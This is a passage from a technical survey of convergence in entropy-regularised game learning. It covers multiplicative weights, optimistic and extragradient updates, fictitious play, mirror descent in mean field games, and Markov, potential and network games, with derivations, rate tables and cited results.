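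Now let $\pi^*$ be the regularised equilibrium and let $D$ measure the distance to it. At $\pi^*$, the quantity $q_i^*(a)-\tau\log\pi_i^*(a)$ is the same for every action, so subtracting it does not affect the calculation. This gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\sum_i\sum_a(\pi_i-\pi_i^*)(q_i-q_i^*)-\tau\sum_i\sum_a(\pi_i-\pi_i^*)(\log\pi_i-\log\pi_i^*).$$

The first sum is zero in any zero-sum game, because each player's term cancels the other's. The second double sum is the relative entropy between current and equilibrium policies, added up in both directions, so it is at least $D$. Therefore

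$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le-\tau D,\qquad D(t)\le e^{-\tau t}D(0).$$

$D$ is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that can only fall along the path. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, use this argument and extend it to sequential games with hidden information.

The bias does not appear in matching pennies, because in its regularised equilibrium both players choose each action with probability $1/2$ at every temperature. Perolat and colleagues also plot a version in which player 1 wins 10 instead of 1 when both players choose the second action. In its Nash equilibrium, both players choose the first action with probability $11/13\approx0.846$. Solving the softmax equations for the regularised equilibrium gives probabilities of 0.675 for player 1 and 0.902 for player 2 at $\tau=1$, and 0.431 and 0.632 at $\tau=10$.

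### How large a step can be

The cancellation requires both policies to be evaluated at the same time, but with a finite step each player responds to the opponent's policy from before the step. Below, $z_t$ is the pair of policies at step $t$, $z^*$ is the regularised equilibrium, and $L$ is the largest absolute payoff in the game. The distance $\|z - z'\|$ between two pairs is the square root of the sum of the two players' squared $\ell_1$ distances.

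Taking logarithms of the update rule and comparing it with the equilibrium condition gives, after summing over both players,

$$(1+\eta\tau)D_{t+1}\le D_t-\mathrm{KL}(z_{t+1},z_t)-\eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(z_{t+1},z^*)+\eta L\,\|z_{t+1}-z^*\|\,\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|.$$

The last term is the error from using old payoffs. It is small because payoffs change by at most $L$ times the change in policy. The two negative terms can absorb it. Pinsker's inequality states that a relative entropy is at least half the squared $\ell_1$ distance, so together they contribute at least

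$$\tfrac12\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|^2+\tfrac12\eta\tau\|z_{t+1}-z^*\|^2.$$

The error, in turn, is at most

$$\frac{\eta L^2}{2\tau}\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|^2+\tfrac12\eta\tau\|z_{t+1}-z^*\|^2,$$

because a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, after suitable scaling. The negative terms cover this whenever $\eta L^2/\tau\le1$. The result is the guarantee that Sokota and colleagues prove:

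$$\eta\le\frac{\tau}{L^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{t+1}\le\frac{D_t}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

In matching pennies $L=1$, so the theorem allows $\eta\le\tau$. Close to the equilibrium, each step multiplies the squared distance of the log-odds from zero by $(1+\eta^2)/(1+\eta\tau)^2$. The numerator comes from the outward spiral and the denominator from the entropy term. For $\tau<1$, this factor is below 1 exactly when $\eta<2\tau/(1-\tau^2)$, roughly twice the guaranteed limit. Convergence near the equilibrium is fastest at $\eta=\tau$, the largest step the theorem allows, where the factor equals the guaranteed $1/(1+\tau^2)$.

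If the step is too large, the policies do not converge even with an entropy term. At $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$ the factor is 1.13, so the policies spiral away from the equilibrium. They never reach the boundary, because the pull towards the uniform policy keeps the log-odds from growing beyond $2/\tau=20$.

The softmax loop converges in matching pennies only above $\tau=1$. With small steps, it also converges at lower $\tau$, but more slowly. At the largest allowed step, reducing $D$ by a factor of a thousand takes about 700 steps at $\tau=0.1$ and 69,000 at $\tau=0.01$. In games that are not zero-sum, the first sum in $dD/dt$ need not vanish, so a small step alone does not guarantee convergence. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) combines the entropy term with optimistic updates, so the step size need not shrink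 with $\tau$.

### Optimistic and extragradient updates

The optimistic version of multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoffs $q_t$ with $2q_t-q_{t-1}$, a prediction that the payoffs will change again by as much as they just did. The first step has no earlier payoffs to use, so it is an ordinary multiplicative weights step, and in the run above $D$ rises from 0.223 to 0.267. $D$ falls in every later step.

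To leading order in $\eta$, an optimistic step lowers $D$ by $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i}(q_i)$, the same amount by which an ordinary step raises it. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that for small steps the decrease is between $\frac{1}{20}\eta^2$ and $\frac54\eta^2$ times the sum of the variances. In matching pennies, their proof requires $\eta\le0.0021$, but near the equilibrium the rule converges for any $\eta$ below $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$.

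Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute the payoffs there, and use them for the real step from the original point. They compute payoffs twice per round, while an optimistic update does so once. In matching pennies with $\eta=0.5$, an extragradient version of multiplicative weights reduces a small distance from equilibrium by about 10 per cent per round.

Both approaches converge to the Nash equilibrium itself, without the bias of an entropy term, but the rate can depend strongly on the game. When a player almost always chooses the same action, the variance of its payoff is close to zero, and an optimistic step makes almost no progress. This happens often if the equilibrium lies near the boundary of the strategy space.

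Let $\delta$ be the smallest probability in a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that $D$ falls geometrically, but their exponent per step contains a factor of the form $e^{-c/\delta}$, where $c$ depends on the start. They also construct games in which such a factor is unavoidable. For example, $e^{-1/\delta}$ is 0.14 at $\delta=0.5$ and about $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\delta=0.05$.

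Cai and colleagues had already shown that no convergence rate can hold for all games of a given size. For every small $\delta$, they give a game with two actions per player in which the duality gap is still above a fixed constant after $1/\delta$ rounds. In its equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first action with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, and player 2 chooses each action about half the time. Early in the run, player 1's first action does better and builds up a large payoff advantage. When player 2 reaches its equilibrium policy, this advantage is still too large for player 1 to respond, so player 2 overshoots. In a simulation with $\delta=0.01$, the probability of player 1's other action became so small that Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision.

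Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that whether any policy produced during learning is close to equilibrium depends on how distance is measured. For every number of rounds $T$, there is a game with two actions per player in which all $T$ policies from a uniform start have a relative entropy of at least $1/9$ to the equilibrium. Yet in every game with two actions per player and a fully mixed equilibrium, at least one of the policies has a duality gap of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. Such a policy can be far from the equilibrium in relative entropy even though neither player could gain much by deviating.

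Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the problem of accumulated advantages. It adds a multiple of the predicted payoffs directly to the probabilities, then projects the result onto the set of valid policies. At the boundary, the projection discards any further advantage, so a player can change direction quickly. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that the duality gap of the algorithm's current policy falls like $1/\sqrt T$, with constants that do not depend on where the equilibrium lies. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes matching lower bounds of order $1/\sqrt T$ for this algorithm and for a class that includes the extragradient method.

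Convergence of the current policy is even slower when players see only the payoff of the action they took. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that no algorithm in which players learn independently can then guarantee a rate better than $T^{-1/4}$ for the current policy, in a measure that also penalises rare large errors. Average policies can reach $T^{-1/2}$. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that the current policy can also reach $T^{-1/2}$ if players observe the opponent's actions as well.

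With an entropy term, the guaranteed factor $1/(1+\eta\tau)$ depends on the temperature, the step size and, through the step limit, the largest payoff, but not on $\delta$. The entropy term therefore gives a predictable rate in every zero-sum game, but it biases the target.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is the oldest of these methods. In each round, every player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past actions. In continuous learning time, a short calculation gives its convergence rate in both two-player zero-sum games and mean field games.

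Let $\bar\nu$ be the average distribution of actions, $b$ the best response to it, and $r$ the rewards it generates. In a mean field game with several steps, $\bar\nu$ and $b$ are distributions over state–action pairs, and transitions must not depend on the population. The average moves at the rate $d\bar\nu/dt=(b-\bar\nu)/t$, and the exploitability is $\varphi=\sum(b-\bar\nu)\,r$. Since $b$ is already optimal, small changes in it do not affect $\varphi$, and so

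$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=t\sum\frac{d\bar\nu}{dt}\,\frac{dr}{dt}-\frac{\varphi}{t}.$$

Monotonicity makes the first term zero or negative. Exploitability then falls at least as fast as $1/t$, the rate Perrin and colleagues proved for mean field games. In a two-player zero-sum game, where $\varphi$ is the duality gap, the first term is zero and the gap falls exactly like $1/t$.

The discrete algorithm can be far slower. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in every zero-sum game, and her argument gives a rate of $T^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of $T^{-1/2}$. In 2025 Wang disproved the conjecture with a game of ten actions per player, in which the duality gap falls only like $T^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game for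 every integer $k\ge2$ with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player, in which the gap falls like $T^{-1/k}$. With 76 actions the rate is $T^{-1/8}$, so reducing the gap tenfold takes a hundred million times as many rounds. They checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant.

The construction starts from rock–paper–scissors, where players repeat each action in ever longer runs. In phase $j$ the three runs last $3j+5$, $3j+6$ and $3j+7$ rounds, and the highest accumulated payoff rises by one over the phase. After $j$ phases this payoff is of order $j$ and the number of rounds $T$ is of order $j^2$, so the gap, which is proportional to their ratio, falls like $1/j$, or $T^{-1/2}$. Each further stage adds actions that let players repeat long stretches of the earlier game. The accumulated payoff then grows like $j^{k-1}$ and the number of rounds like $j^k$.

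The examples that Abernethy and colleagues construct also apply to mean field games. In them, both players choose the same action in every round, so a single population that best-responds to its own average produces the same sequence. An agent's reward is the expected payoff of its action against a randomly chosen member of the population. This population game satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition with equality. The rate of $1/\sqrt T$ that Perrin and colleagues conjectured for discrete fictitious play therefore fails in some games that satisfy only the weak inequality.

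The discrete algorithm works well in easier games. In the left–right game, if the first round puts 80 per cent of players on the left, the running average of the share on the left is 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.56 over the first five rounds. Each later round sends everyone to one side but has less weight in the average, so the average swings less each time.

### Online mirror descent in mean field games

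Online mirror descent is the mean field version of multiplicative weights. Each round has three parts:

1. A forward pass computes the mean field that the current policy generates.
2. A backward pass computes the value of each action if the agent follows the current policy afterwards. It averages over that policy's actions where the best-response calculation takes a maximum.
3. The algorithm adds $\eta$ times these values to a running total for each time, state and action. The new policy is the softmax of the totals.

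In the left–right game with $\eta=1$, the share $p$ on the left moves from 0.8 to 0.687, 0.602 and 0.552, so the policy approaches the equilibrium without an entropy term or averaging. In continuous learning time, the relative entropy of the fair coin with respect to the current policy changes at the rate $-2(p-\tfrac12)^2$, which is the Lasry–Lions expression for this game. Crowding therefore makes the relative entropy decrease, whereas in matching pennies it does not decrease.

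The decrease disappears when the Lasry–Lions condition holds only with equality. In a population version of rock–paper–scissors with wins and losses of equal size, solutions of the differential equation follow closed orbits around the point where all three actions have equal shares. Adding an entropy term restores convergence, as it does in matching pennies.

Yardim and colleagues list online mirror descent in continuous learning time as reaching an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in time of order $1/\varepsilon$, the same as fictitious play, when rewards are monotone and transitions do not depend on the population.

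### Assumptions, targets and rates

In this table, $t$ is continuous learning time and $T$ is the number of rounds. The first nine rows are for two-player zero-sum games and the last two are for mean field games whose transitions do not depend on the population.

| Rule | Further assumptions | Target | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, differential equation | None | Nash | Average policy | $1/t$ |
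| Multiplicative weights, discrete | $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Nash | Average policy | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | Players remember what they have seen and done | Nash | Average policy | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Fictitious play, differential equation | None | Nash | Average policy | $1/t$ |
| Fictitious play, discrete | None | Nash | Average policy | As slow as $T^{-1/k}$ in some games, for every $k$ |
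| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Small fixed $\eta$ | Nash | Average policy | $1/T$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Small $\eta$; unique, fully mixed equilibrium | Nash | Current policy | Geometric, but extremely slow for small $\delta$ |
| Optimistic gradient descent-ascent | Small fixed $\eta$ | Nash | Current policy | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Multiplicative weights with an entropy term | $\eta\le\tau/L^2$ | Regularised equilibrium | Current policy | $(1+\eta\tau)^{-T}$ |
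| Mean field fictitious play, differential equation | Monotone rewards | Nash | Average policy | $1/t$ |
| Online mirror descent, differential equation | Strictly monotone rewards | Nash | Current policy | $1/t$, as listed by Yardim and colleagues |

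## Games with a few players

In a two-player zero-sum game, adding an entropy term and taking small steps guarantees convergence at any positive temperature, but convergence is slow at the low temperatures needed to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Better update rules speed up convergence, and some of the guarantees also hold for games with states, hidden information or more players.

### Why the regularised equilibrium is unique

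Let $x$ and $y$ be the policies of players 1 and 2, written as lists of probabilities, and let $R$ be the matrix of player 1's payoffs. Player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises

$$f_\tau(x,y)=x^\top Ry+\tau H(x)-\tau H(y).$$

Without the entropy terms, a zero-sum game can have many equilibria. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has two ways of showing heads, with identical payoffs. Any split of the probability of 1/2 between them gives a Nash equilibrium.

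The entropy terms leave only one equilibrium. At a regularised equilibrium, $q_i(a)-\tau\log\pi_i(a)$ is the same for all of player $i$'s actions. If there were two such equilibria, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, comparing their conditions would give

$$\sum_i\sum_a(\pi_i-\pi_i')(q_i-q_i')=\tau\sum_i\sum_a(\pi_i-\pi_i')(\log\pi_i-\log\pi_i').$$

The left side is zero in every zero-sum game. The right side is $\tau$ times the sum of the relative entropies between the two equilibria in both directions, so it is zero only if the equilibria are the same.

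The entropy terms also determine which Nash equilibrium the path approaches as $\tau$ falls. Let $(x_\tau,y_\tau)$ be the regularised equilibrium and $(x^*,y^*)$ any Nash equilibrium. Since neither player gains in the regularised game by switching to its Nash policy,

$$f_\tau(x^*,y_\tau)\le f_\tau(x_\tau,y_\tau)\le f_\tau(x_\tau,y^*).$$

A Nash policy guarantees each player the value of the game, so $x^{*\top}Ry_\tau\ge x_\tau^\top Ry^*$. Dropping the payoffs from the comparison therefore leaves $H(x^*)+H(y^*)\le H(x_\tau)+H(y_\tau)$. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the path converges to the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy. In the example, player 1 uses each way of showing heads with probability 1/4 in the limit.

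### Extragradient updates

Many algorithms for regularised games use the rule

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp(\eta\,q(a)).$$

The new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the softmax response to $q$, with weight $\eta\tau$ on the response. Magnetic mirror descent uses the same rule with $\eta/(1+\eta\tau)$ in place of $\eta$. With a fixed reference policy $\rho$, which must give every action some probability, its update is

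$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\bigl(\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta\tau}e^{\eta q_t(a)}\bigr)^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

As Sokota and colleagues prove, the step limit $\eta\le\tau/L^2$ and the geometric rate from the previous section hold for any such $\rho$.

This step limit is small at low temperatures because each player responds to the opponent's old policy. Cen and colleagues start from an idealised rule in which $q$ is the payoff against the opponent's next policy. With $D$, $z_t$ and $z^*$ defined as in the previous section, comparing the update with the equilibrium condition now gives an exact identity:

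$$D_{t+1}+\eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(z_{t+1},z^*)+(1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(z_{t+1},z_t)=(1-\eta\tau)\,D_t.$$

There is no error term, so $D$ shrinks by at least the factor $1-\eta\tau$ for every $\eta$ up to $1/\tau$. At $\eta=1/\tau$ a single step reaches the equilibrium. But the players cannot carry out this rule directly, because each needs the other's next policy first.

Cen and colleagues therefore replace the next policy with a prediction. Their predictive update is an extragradient method, which uses the opponent's trial policy as the prediction. The optimistic version saves a payoff calculation by reusing the payoffs from the previous round's trial policies for the new trial step. Both methods retain the guarantee $D_t\le(1-\eta\tau)^tD_0$, with these step limits:

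$$\eta\le\frac{1}{\tau+2L}\ \text{(predictive)},\qquad \eta\le\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{2\tau+2L},\frac{1}{4L}\Bigr\}\ \text{(optimistic)}.$$

Neither limit goes to zero as the temperature does. The table shows the number of rounds after which the theorems guarantee a thousandfold reduction of $D$ in matching pennies, where $L=1$, using the largest allowed steps.

| $\tau$ | Magnetic mirror descent | Predictive update | Optimistic update |
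|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 690 | 142 | 273 |
| 0.01 | 69,000 | 1,385 | 2,760 |
| 0.001 | 6,900,000 | 13,800 | 27,600 |

The predictive update takes half as many rounds as the optimistic one at low temperatures but calculates payoffs twice per round, so the total work is about the same. Magnetic mirror descent is simpler, but its guarantee requires modestly more payoff calculations than either of the other two at $\tau=0.1$ and 250 times as many at $\tau=0.001$.

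Each player needs to know only the expected payoff of each of its own actions against the opponent's policy, and doesn't need the whole payoff matrix or the opponent's actions. The number of actions has little effect on these guarantees, because $D_0$ is at most $2\log n$ if both players have $n$ actions and start from the uniform policy.

### Choosing the temperature for a target accuracy

To get an approximate Nash equilibrium, we need to convert closeness in the regularised game into closeness in the original one. For any deviations $x'$ and $y'$ from the policies $x$ and $y$,

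$$x'^\top Ry-x^\top Ry'=f_\tau(x',y)-f_\tau(x,y')+\tau\bigl(H(x)+H(y)-H(x')-H(y')\bigr).$$

The largest possible value of the left side is the duality gap. On the right, the difference of the $f_\tau$ terms is at most the duality gap of the regularised game, and the entropies add at most $2\tau\log n$. Therefore

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\text{regularised gap}+2\tau\log n.$$

With $\tau=\varepsilon/(4\log n)$, the bias is at most $\varepsilon/2$, so running the algorithm until the regularised gap is below $\varepsilon/2$ gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Cen and colleagues use half this temperature, which changes only the constants.

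The algorithm needs about $1/(\eta\tau)$ rounds, times a logarithmic factor. For the predictive and optimistic updates, $\eta$ is of order $1/L$, so the total is of order $L\log n/\varepsilon$, again up to a logarithm. In a game with 100 actions per player and payoffs between $-1$ and 1, the bound for the predictive update is about 4,100 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 58,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. For magnetic mirror descent, $\eta$ is proportional to $\tau$, so the same conversion gives a total of order $L^2(\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

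The regularised method's $1/\varepsilon$ round count applies to the current policy and does not require a unique Nash equilibrium. By comparison, optimistic gradient descent-ascent has a $1/\sqrt T$ rate, which corresponds to $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. But the user of a regularised method has to choose the accuracy in advance, and must lower $\tau$ to improve it.

### Zero-sum games with states

In a zero-sum Markov game, the players' actions also affect which state comes next. If $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from state $s'$ and $\beta$ is the discount factor, then in state $s$ the players face a matrix game with payoffs

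$$Q(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

With an entropy term, $V(s)$ is the value of the regularised matrix game in state $s$, which replaces the log-sum-exp in the single-agent recursion. If no payoff in a matrix game changes by more than $c$, neither does the value, so each round of the recursion shrinks any error by a factor of $\beta$. As with a single agent, this holds at every temperature.

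Cen and colleagues turn this into two nested loops. The inner loop approximately solves the regularised matrix game in every state, and the outer loop updates the values. With rewards between 0 and 1, finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game takes on the order of $1/((1-\beta)^3\varepsilon)$ rounds in total, ignoring logarithms. The temperature must now be proportional to $(1-\beta)\varepsilon/\log n$, because the entropy bonuses add up over about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps.

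Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, remove the inner loop. In each round, the players take one optimistic step in every state and then move each value part of the way towards the regularised payoff of their current policies:

$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\,V(s)+\eta\tau\,\bigl(\text{current regularised payoff in state } s\bigr).$$

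The values define the matrix games the players learn to solve. If the values change too fast, the policies cannot adapt in time, but changing them too slowly slows the whole algorithm. The weight $\eta\tau$ balances these two effects and still gives a geometric rate.

In discounted games, this simpler algorithm has a weaker guarantee. It needs on the order of $|S|/((1-\beta)^5\varepsilon)$ rounds, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and the theorem requires a step size $\eta\le(1-\beta)^3/(32{,}000\,|S|)$. With 100 states and $\beta=0.99$, the largest allowed step size is about $3\times10^{-13}$, compared with about 0.005 for the nested method. The theorem shows that a single loop can converge, but the step size it requires is too small to use in practice.

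The result is much better for games with a finite horizon $H$. The limit is $\eta\le1/(8H)$, and about $H^3/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough, whatever the number of states. The last step of the game has fixed payoffs, so its policies converge first. The payoffs one step earlier then settle, so the policies at that step converge next, and so on back to the first step.

Both methods assume that the players can compute expected payoffs exactly. The single-loop method also requires them to share the entropies of their policies, because its value update uses these entropies as well as the expected payoffs.

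### Sequential games with hidden information

In poker, players do not know the full state because they cannot see each other's cards. A player must use the same strategy in all states that look the same to them, so solving a separate matrix game for each state no longer works.

One solution is to describe a policy by the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own actions. If a player raises with probability 0.2 and later calls with probability 0.5, the sequence "raise, call" has weight 0.1. The expected payoff is linear in each player's sequence weights, as it is in $x$ and $y$ in a matrix game, so the convergence proof still applies. The regulariser becomes the dilated entropy, which weights the entropy at each decision point in proportion to the probability that the player's own actions lead there. Sokota and colleagues prove that magnetic mirror descent with this regulariser converges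 geometrically to a regularised equilibrium.

A simpler method applies the ordinary update at every decision point, using the expected value of each action there. Its fixed points are the agent quantal response equilibria that McKelvey and Palfrey defined in 1998, in which each decision point is treated as a separate player. The proof does not cover this version, because the terms that cancel in a matrix game need not cancel here. The value of an action depends on how likely each hidden situation is, which depends on the opponent's policy through Bayes' rule, so the payoffs are no longer linear in that policy.

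It nevertheless converged in all four games that Sokota and colleagues tested: two small poker games, a version of liar's dice and a board game with hidden moves. The largest, Leduc poker, has 9,300 non-terminal positions. They also lowered the temperature and the step size over time to approach a Nash equilibrium. The resulting policies were competitive with those of counterfactual regret minimisation, but the variant of counterfactual regret minimisation that uses regret matching$^+$ did best overall.

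### Potential games

When the game is not zero-sum, the terms that cancelled above can push the policies away from equilibrium. In a potential game, a common function $\Phi$, called the potential, serves the same purpose as the cancellation. Whenever one agent alone changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The simplest case is a game in which all agents receive the same payoff, and $\Phi$ is that payoff.

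Agents in a potential game can reach a Nash equilibrium without an entropy term if they take turns. Each improvement by one agent raises $\Phi$, and there are only finitely many combinations of actions, so the process must stop. But if two agents who want to be on the same side start on opposite sides and best-respond at the same time, they swap sides forever.

Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, show that entropy-regularised agents can update simultaneously. Each agent applies the geometric-mean rule to its own payoffs. The regularised game is again a potential game, with potential $\Phi+\tau\sum_iH(\pi_i)$, and small steps let the agents climb it together. For $N$ agents with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a potential between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$, the theorem requires

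$$\eta\le\frac{1}{2\bigl(\min\{\sqrt N,\,2\Phi_{\max}\}+\tau\bigr)}.$$

This guarantee is weaker than the one for zero-sum games. Several regularised equilibria can exist at low temperatures, as in the left–right game with agents who want to join the majority, so the distance to one target cannot measure progress. The theorem instead bounds the most an agent could gain by deviating in the regularised game, averaged over all $T$ rounds. This average falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so some of the policies are close to an equilibrium, but the last one may not be.

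Computing an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. For two agents with a common payoff between 0 and 1 and ten actions each, the bound is about 20 million rounds for $\varepsilon=0.1$. When all agents have a common payoff, the bound does not grow with the number of agents. Unlike earlier proofs, the proof of this bound does not assume that the equilibria are isolated.

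### General games at high temperatures

Without a zero-sum or potential structure, convergence proofs rely on a high temperature. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, study the same rule in arbitrary games with rewards between 0 and 1. They prove geometric convergence if

$$\tau>2\sum_i|A_i|,$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions of agent $i$. In their first experiment, three agents have 3, 4 and 5 actions, so the threshold is 24. At that temperature, an agent with five actions chooses even the best one with a probability of at most 20.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if it chose at random.

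Most of this threshold comes from the proof. Suppose that each agent's reward depends on at most $d$ others, and that any one of them can change it by at most $\delta$ by switching actions. Compare two runs of the algorithm, and let $w$ be the largest span, over all agents, of the difference between their log-probabilities in the two runs. By the span bound for the softmax, no agent's policies differ by more than $w/2$ in $\ell_1$ distance. The span of the resulting difference in action values is then at most $\delta d\,w/2$. One step therefore multiplies $w$ by at most

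$$1-\eta\tau+\frac{\eta\,\delta d}{2}.$$

For $\eta\le1/\tau$, the rule is a contraction whenever $\tau>\delta d/2$, regardless of the number of actions. In the three-agent example, $\delta\le1$ and $d=2$, so the threshold on $\tau$ falls from 24 to 1. At $\tau=1$, an agent chooses the best of five actions up to 40 per cent of the time, which is still far from a best response.

In the experiment, which used randomly generated rewards, a temperature of about $\tau=0.1$ was enough for the agents to converge, but they failed to converge when the temperature was close to zero. Sun and colleagues suggest that random rewards are easier than the worst case. Their stated formula for the step size gives a negative number at $\tau=0.1$, so the runs at low temperatures must have used a different step size.

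### Smooth Q-learning on networks

Researchers in multi-agent learning also use these dynamics to model exploration. In smooth Q-learning, each agent keeps a score $Q(a)$ for each action, moves it towards the latest reward with $Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q(a)+\alpha r(a)$, and plays the softmax of $Q/\tau$. If $r(a)$ is the expected reward and $\alpha=\eta\tau$, this is exactly the geometric-mean rule. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the rule becomes the differential equation from the previous section.

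In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) study entropy-regularised learning in networks where each agent plays a two-player game with each neighbour and uses the same policy in every game. If the agents' payoffs, multiplied by fixed positive weights, always sum to zero, the payoff terms cancel as they do in two-player zero-sum games. The policies then converge exponentially fast to a unique regularised equilibrium at every positive temperature, for any number of agents.

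Such networks can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, so the agents' temperatures affect which one they approach. All agents need a positive temperature, because the policies can cycle if some have a temperature of zero.

In other networks, the temperature must make up for the part of the game that does not cancel. Let $R_{kl}$ be the matrix of agent $k$'s payoffs against neighbour $l$, and $\Delta_k$ the difference between agent $k$'s current and equilibrium policies. In the equation for $dD/dt$, the sum that was zero is now

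$$\sum_{\text{pairs }k,l}\Delta_k^\top\bigl(R_{kl}+R_{lk}^\top\bigr)\Delta_l.$$

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, call the largest norm of these combined matrices the intensity of identical interests, $\sigma$. It is zero if every pair plays a zero-sum game. Let $G$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, and $\|G\|$ its largest absolute eigenvalue. The sum above is at most $\tfrac12\sigma\|G\|\sum_k\|\Delta_k\|^2$, where $\|\Delta_k\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, while the entropy term is at most $-\tau\sum_k\|\Delta_k\|^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. The policies therefore converge if

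$$\tau>\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\|G\|.$$

Hussain and colleagues state this condition for networks where every pair plays the same game, but the calculation does not need that assumption.

The table applies the condition to two of their games. The first, a version of a game by Shapley, has $\sigma=2$. The second is rock–paper–scissors with small payoffs for ties, 0.01 for one player and $-0.05$ for the other, which gives $\sigma=0.04$.

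| Network | Shapley, 15 agents | Shapley, 101 agents | Near zero-sum, 15 agents | Near zero-sum, 101 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Star | 3.7 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Every pair connected | 14 | 100 | 0.28 | 2 |

In simulations, the lowest temperature at which the agents converged followed the same pattern. As the number of agents increased, it stayed constant in a ring, grew linearly when every pair was connected, and grew more slowly in a star.

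Part of this growth comes from adding up payoffs over neighbours. In a fully connected network of 101 agents, each agent plays 100 games at once, so its total payoff is larger. If each agent received its average payoff over neighbours, the threshold in the Shapley game would be 1 for rings and fully connected networks of any size. Mean field games have this scaling, since one agent's influence on another shrinks like $1/N$. In the general games of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, a single opponent can change an agent's whole reward.

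Hussain and colleagues also give an exact formula for what an agent could gain by deviating from a regularised equilibrium. There, each action value equals $\tau\log\pi(a)$ plus a constant, so the gain is

$$\max_aq(a)-\sum_a\pi(a)q(a)=\tau\Bigl(\max_a\log\pi(a)+H(\pi)\Bigr).$$

An agent can use its own policy and temperature to calculate how much it could gain by deviating, without knowing the payoffs. For example, it could gain 0.269 if it plays two actions with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269 at $\tau=1$, and nothing if it plays all actions equally often.

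The agents start at a temperature where convergence is certain. A central coordinator then uses the formula to repeatedly lower the temperature of the agent with the most to gain. It stops when the policies no longer converge and returns the last equilibrium found. In experiments with 15 agents on a ring, this reduced exploitability, but the method does not guarantee a particular accuracy in advance.

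### Why low temperatures are hard in general

A better algorithm could lower these thresholds for many games, but probably not for all. At low enough temperatures, finding a regularised equilibrium of a two-player game is at least as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete.

A zero-sum game with more than two players can be as hard to solve as a general two-player game, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and pays the other two their rewards. The networks of Leonardos and colleagues avoid this problem because each payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only two agents. The added player's payoff depends jointly on the other two players' actions, so it generally can't be written as such a sum.

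Adding states can make equilibria hard to compute even in these networks. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, study discounted games in which the agents play a zero-sum network game in every state. Finding an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend on the state but not on time, is PPAD-hard unless the network is a star. A fast method for low temperatures is therefore unlikely here too, except on star networks, although the matrix game in each state is easy to solve. If policies may also depend on time, Park and colleagues can compute an approximate equilibrium by working backward from a distant final step, as in a finite-horizon game.

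## Monotone mean field games and moving reference policies

In games with a few players, convergence at low temperatures depended on zero-sum payoffs or a common potential. Monotonicity plays the same role in mean field games, where it lets an algorithm with small enough steps reach the regularised equilibrium at any positive temperature. The algorithm can also remove the bias from regularisation by moving the reference policy instead of lowering the temperature.

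### What monotonicity replaces

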